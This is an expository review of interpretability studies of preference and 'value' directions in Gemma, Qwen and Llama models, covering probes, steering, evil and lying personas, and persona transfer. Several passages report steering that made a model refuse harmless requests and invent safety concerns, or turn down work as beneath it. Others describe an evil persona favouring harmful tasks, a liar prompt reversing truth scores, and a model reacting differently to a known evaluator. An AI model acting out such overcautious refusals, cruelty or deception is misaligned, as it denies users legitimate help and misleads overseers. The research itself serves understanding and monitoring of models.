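### The same task under a different attitude

The researchers also kept the tasks the same and used instructions to change the model's preferences. They chose eight subjects that they had not used in training, including cheese, cats and rainy weather, and wrote six tasks about each. They then added instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" and measured how much the model's choices and the probe's score changed for each task. On tasks about the named subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

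Half the instructions express love and half express hate, so a probe could get much of that correlation just by moving in the right direction each time. Other tests were harder:

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| "You hate cheese", with a maths problem about cheese | Changes in score and choice correlate at 0.86 |
| "You love cheese; you find math tedious", or the reverse | Changes in score and choice correlate at 0.88 |
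| One sentence in a ten-sentence biography (Gemma) | Matching task moves most, out of 50, in 36 of 40 comparisons |
| The same, in Qwen | Matching task moves most in 26 of 28 comparisons |

The instructions about cheese and maths are the most informative. A network could pass the simple cheese test by representing "this task is about something the prompt praises", without evaluating anything. But a prompt that praises cheese and complains about maths doesn't specify how to treat a maths problem about cheese. The model has to resolve that conflict, and the probe's score tracked how it did so.

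With the simple instructions in place, the model's refitted utilities had a correlation of only 0.11 with its usual ones. The original probe, applied to the new hidden states, predicted the refitted utilities with a correlation of 0.63.

### The evil persona

The previous test added a taste for cheese, and the next one reverses the model's values. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. For each pair, they gave Gemma both requests, each followed by a reply that fulfils it, and subtracted the probe's score for the benign version from its score for the harmful one. They did this with the Assistant, the character a chat model plays by default, and with a prompt describing a man who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They repeated the test with a text encoder fitted to the same utilities.

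| Harmful score minus benign score | Assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

The gap changed sign for the preference probe, as expected if the evil character prefers harmful tasks, but not for the encoder. The researchers conclude that description alone can't produce the reversal. A third persona, Aura, who claims to have an inner life but isn't cruel, narrowed the gap without reversing it, so role-play in general doesn't explain the reversal.

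The preference probe and the encoder do differ, but less sharply than the difference in sign suggests. The evil prompt removed 69% of the encoder's gap, so the persona clearly affected the encoder's scores. In another setting, an instruction to lie completely reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements. The preference probe's gap reversed only in Gemma after the reply. In Qwen, and in both models before any reply, the gap shrank towards zero but did not cross it.

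### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers gave Gemma two tasks, adding the vector to the hidden states at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. They used strengths up to 6% of the average length of a hidden state. At the highest strength, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they swapped the signs, it chose the same task about 1% of the time. The vector affected choices nearly as much when one task was harmful and the other benign, while a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

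Steering only one of the tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were benign, subtracting the vector from one made the model avoid that task almost every time, but adding the vector made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that ordinary tasks are already near the top of the scale, which would leave more room to lower a task's value than to raise it.

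Their earlier experiment shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where the model was undecided. It used a probe from layer 31, but the later paper found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26. The layer where a probe predicts best can therefore be a poor place to steer. The researchers picked the 6% limit after seeing the results, so 99% may be slightly too high, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact limit.

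Gilg and colleagues used activation patching to trace the choice through later layers. They ran the same pair of tasks in both orders and copied the hidden state at the end of one prompt into the other. Copying it at layers 28 to 34 often reversed the choice, but copying it up to layer 24 or from layer 35 on hardly ever did. So the model seems to evaluate the tasks at their own tokens, gather the result at the end of the prompt, and then act on it. The result includes which task to do, since the patch reversed about 84% of choices with the original tasks but 31% with unrelated ones. Renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 lowered the 84% only to 75%, so most of the effect does not depend on the letters.

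Removing the preference vector hardly affected Gemma's choices, but removing a random direction changed up to a quarter of them. The researchers suggest that the random directions disturbed other dimensions that the model uses to choose. Removing a random direction may also have removed more of the hidden state, because a random direction can overlap with the few dimensions where hidden states are very large, while a probe may put little weight on those. Matching the size of the two changes, as Khan and colleagues did for emotion, would help test this second explanation.

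Steering along the vector affects both which tasks the model chooses and how readily it refuses requests and raises ethical concerns.

### True and false statements

The vector also separates true statements from false ones, although the researchers derived it only from choices between tasks. They tested it on 500 true and 500 false everyday claims that both models could judge correctly. The average scores for true and false claims differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, those differences correspond to AUCs of about 0.91 and 0.82.

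This fits the overlap between approval and assent in the Valence-Assent Axis, but the vector does not detect truth as such. When the prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar, the score difference between true and false statements went from +1.9 to −1.84, so false statements scored higher by nearly as much as true ones had before. The preference vector seems to follow what the character would rather say. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an instruction to play a dishonest person left truth probes close to chance rather than reversing their scores.

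A text encoder fitted to the same utilities distinguished true from false claims about as well as the preference vector did, which weakens this evidence too. The link between truth and preference may come from the texts themselves. For example, false claims may resemble the kinds of requests that models avoid.

### Preference or compliance with the prompt

In most of these tests, the prompt specifies what the model should like. The vector might therefore measure how well a task or reply fits the instructions rather than how much the model favours it. The evil persona's result could be explained this way, because the reversal appeared only after a reply in which the character had done something he enjoys according to the prompt.

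Steering a longer reply gives the objection more support. When Gilg and colleagues added the vector throughout Gemma's answers to open questions, the evil persona became more evil and a contrarian persona became more contrarian. On a scale of evilness that starts at 1, the evil persona's score rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at 1.02 at every steering strength. A vector that made the model follow its persona prompt more closely would have this effect.

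In the experiment on task choices, however, the evil persona chose whichever task had the vector added to its tokens, including benign tasks that the persona prompt describes as disgusting. A vector that increased compliance with that prompt should instead push the persona towards harmful tasks wherever it was added. Moving the prompt to an earlier turn made little difference. The probability of choosing the steered task ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the prompt and the tasks were in the same turn.

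The researchers also note that they fitted the probe to the Assistant, which had no persona prompt to comply with. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, since a feature for compliance could still correlate with what the Assistant prefers. Steering the Assistant's answers to open questions gives stronger evidence. Subtracting the vector made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns, while adding enough of it made the model turn down work as beneath it. The model disobeyed the user in both cases, for opposite reasons, so the vector can't simply measure obedience.

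A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* raised another objection, which is harder to answer: the probe might detect whatever the model's answer is likely to focus on, which need not involve evaluation. Adding such a signal to a task's tokens would also make the model choose that task. The author replied that the probe reads each task alone, with no alternative to compare it with. That rules out a detector of the winning option, but the probe could still detect how likely the model is to take up a given task. Gilg and colleagues accept that their evidence does not exclude every explanation based on how salient a task is. One way to test this would be to ask the model which task it wants to *avoid*. Adding the vector to a task's tokens should make the model name that task less often if the vector represents goodness, and more often if it represents salience.

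### Whose preferences the vector follows

If the vector represents preference, it represents the preference of whichever character the model is playing. To study this, the researchers measured the utilities of seven personas in Gemma: the Assistant, Aura, the evil character, a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian and a slacker. They chose most of these personas from a larger set so that the personas' preferences would differ.

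In all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences alone would explain. The most striking case is the evil persona. Its utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.15, yet the probe trained on the Assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24.

A correlation of 0.24 is weak, though, since it accounts for only 6% of the variance. The probes also remained strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. Across the 30 combinations of training and test personas that don't involve the Assistant, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the test persona's utilities, but 0.67 with the training persona's. So when a probe trained on the mathematician is applied to the slacker, its predictions usually match the mathematician's utilities better than the slacker's.

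Transfer also varies greatly with the persona and how researchers create it. The table gives results for probes trained on the Assistant.

| Model | Persona tested | Source of the persona | Correlation with its utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Practical Midwesterner | Prompt | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Lover of beauty | Prompt | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Villain | Prompt | 0.38 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Evil character, earlier study | Prompt | −0.16 |
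| Gemma-3-27B | Evil character, later study | Prompt | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Secretly malicious adviser | Fine-tuning | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | Sadist | Fine-tuning | −0.10 |

The two studies of the evil character used nearly the same prompt in the same model but found correlations of opposite sign. They used different layers, tokens and tasks, so the result for this persona is fragile. In Qwen, transfer from the fine-tuned sadist back to the Assistant also failed, with a correlation of 0.05, although a probe trained on the sadist predicted the sadist's own preferences at 0.71. Gilg and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create a partly separate set of preferences. They also raise the possibility that Gemma shares a representation across personas because it is smaller and has to compress more. Either explanation could be right, since no experiment compared prompts with fine-tuning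 in models of the same family but different sizes.

Steering transferred much better than prediction. The Assistant's vector moved the other personas' choices from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average, and it also worked on the evil persona. This difference would make sense if all the personas choose tasks by the same signal but calculate it differently. Adding to the signal would then work for every persona, but reading it accurately would require a probe that ignores everything specific to one persona.

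Some writers think that a single underlying agent plays every persona. If that agent had its own preferences, probes might show a consistent pull towards them. The researchers looked for such a pull towards the Assistant and found none that distinguished it from other personas. After they accounted for the training and test personas, the predictions resembled the mathematician's utilities slightly more than the Assistant's. This is limited evidence against an underlying agent, because its preferences might not resemble those of any persona they measured.

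A probe fitted to one persona may give the wrong answer about another, which is a practical problem for safety teams. A probe that scores harmful tasks low in the Assistant reflects the Assistant's preferences and can't show what the model would favour in a different role. Similarly, a deception detector trained on one character's lies may miss those of a character that regards lying as admirable. Training on four personas instead of one, with the total number of training tasks held at 2,000, raised the average correlation for an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71. Pooling personas probably helps for the same reason that pooling topics does.

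After removing the preference vector from Gemma, the researchers found a second direction that followed the preferences of various personas about as well as the original, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. By that stage, probes no longer worked on left-out topics. A direction can therefore pass the persona test while depending heavily on familiar topics, so tests on new personas cannot replace tests on new topics as evidence that the vector represents evaluation.

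*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream* (2026) found that models' preferences were consistent and reliably predicted the advice they gave, but did not consistently predict how well they did tasks. On complex tasks where the models acted as agents, their preferences made no detectable difference to performance.

### A signal of expected success

While working on a task, a model may also represent how well the work is going. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for such a representation in Qwen3-8B. They took the word "value" from reinforcement learning, where the value of a state is the reward an agent can expect from that point on. A high value means that the current approach will probably succeed, whatever the goal is.

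The researchers built their axis from a guessing game. A player must rewrite paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player works out the rule, it succeeds on the first try. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 of these conversations, with 50 criteria, so that they could control when that happened.

The axis is a difference of means, computed within the first paragraph the player writes after discovering the rule. For example, if the rule is to include a dash, the player might write, "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." Success becomes certain once the player writes the dash, which divides the text into an earlier and a later part. The researchers averaged Qwen's hidden states over each part, subtracted the earlier average from the later one, and averaged the differences over all the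 conversations.

On 25 new criteria, the axis distinguished words after the decisive point from words before it with an AUC above 0.95. Some of this could come from position, because the "after" words always come later in the paragraph. But position would not explain how the axis behaves in mathematics and programming.

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen attempt 455 questions from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and then asked it whether its answer was correct. Readings on the axis were higher at a "yes" than at a "no". When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, readings were higher at a "no". The axis therefore passes a reversed-answer test of the kind that would determine what the Valence-Assent Axis measures. Readings taken before the model replied separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUC above 0.75.

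The readings were also lower in solutions where the model corrected itself, and dropped sharply just before words like "Wait" or "Actually". To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the model along the axis. Raising the value made the model less likely to stop and reconsider, and lowering it had the opposite effect. The model's code also had fewer lines and comments at high values, while at low values it was longer and full of rambling explanations.

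Besides expected success, the axis may also respond to how orderly or familiar a text looks. In 225 programming problems, correct solutions tended to score higher than damaged versions. But one kind of damage, replacing variable names with single letters, lowered scores more than real bugs did, even though it only made the code harder to read and didn't stop it from working.

The direction also does not measure approval. Among more than 55,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, those with the lowest readings included "is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*. Those with the highest readings were mostly requests to extract a fact from a passage in a strict format. The base model did not show this pattern. Post-training more likely made Qwen confident about tasks with an exact answer than taught it to dislike the subjects of the low-scoring prompts.

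### How a word acquires value

Preference training can change which things raise the value reading. Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. They trained 50 copies of Qwen, each to pick a different word, such as "grapefruit" or "accordion", from a short list. Nothing in the training referred to the value axis.

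Training raised the rate at which a copy picked its word from 27% to 88%. The researchers then put each word on the list into the model's reply in turn and compared the readings. The preferred word had the highest reading in 21% of cases before training and 36% after, and the figure rose for 44 of the 50 words. The effect extended to ordinary sentences, such as one about musicians on cruise ships, in which "accordion" had a higher reading in the copy trained to prefer it. Across such sentences, the average increase was about 25 times as large as for words that a copy had not been trained on.

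Rewarding a copy for its choice of word attached a value to the word itself, and that value carried over to unrelated programming work. When the researchers asked a copy to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as it did when they steered it towards high value. Other words did not have this effect. Copies trained to avoid a word wrote longer code with more comments when they had to use it.

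Training can also attach value to a situation. Other researchers had trained a larger Llama-based model to recognise a fictitious company as a tester of AI systems. In that model, prompts mentioning the company had higher value readings than ordinary prompts, while the original model showed no difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model may associate evaluation with reward, or may find evaluations easier because the criteria for success are clearer.

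These results show one way a topic can acquire an evaluation. Training only has to connect a particular word or setting to a general axis that already exists. But the results for words could have a simpler explanation. DPO also makes the preferred word more probable and the avoided word less probable, and if the axis represents confidence, it might respond to how expected the model's own words are. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could make a word more common in the model's replies without rewarding it over alternatives, then check whether its value reading rises as much as it does after DPO.

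The preferred word's reading rose only when the word appeared in the model's own reply. In the user's list of options, the preferred word had the highest reading 19% of the time before training and 20% after. Steering the word upwards in that list did not make the model choose it more often. In Gemma, by contrast, steering a task's description with the preference vector almost completely determines whether the model picks that task.

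A second axis from the same game behaves more like the preference vector. Jiang and colleagues built it by comparing whole paragraphs written before and after the player first heard +1, and called it the boundary axis. DPO raised the preferred word's reading on this axis both in the user's list and in the reply. Steering the word along the axis in the list also made the model pick it more often, but only from 38% to 44% of cases. They interpret the boundary axis as a general measure of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to please the user, and the value axis as the model's confidence in what it is doing. If they are right, Qwen represents "this is a good option" and "this is going well" along different directions, and one kind of training can change both.
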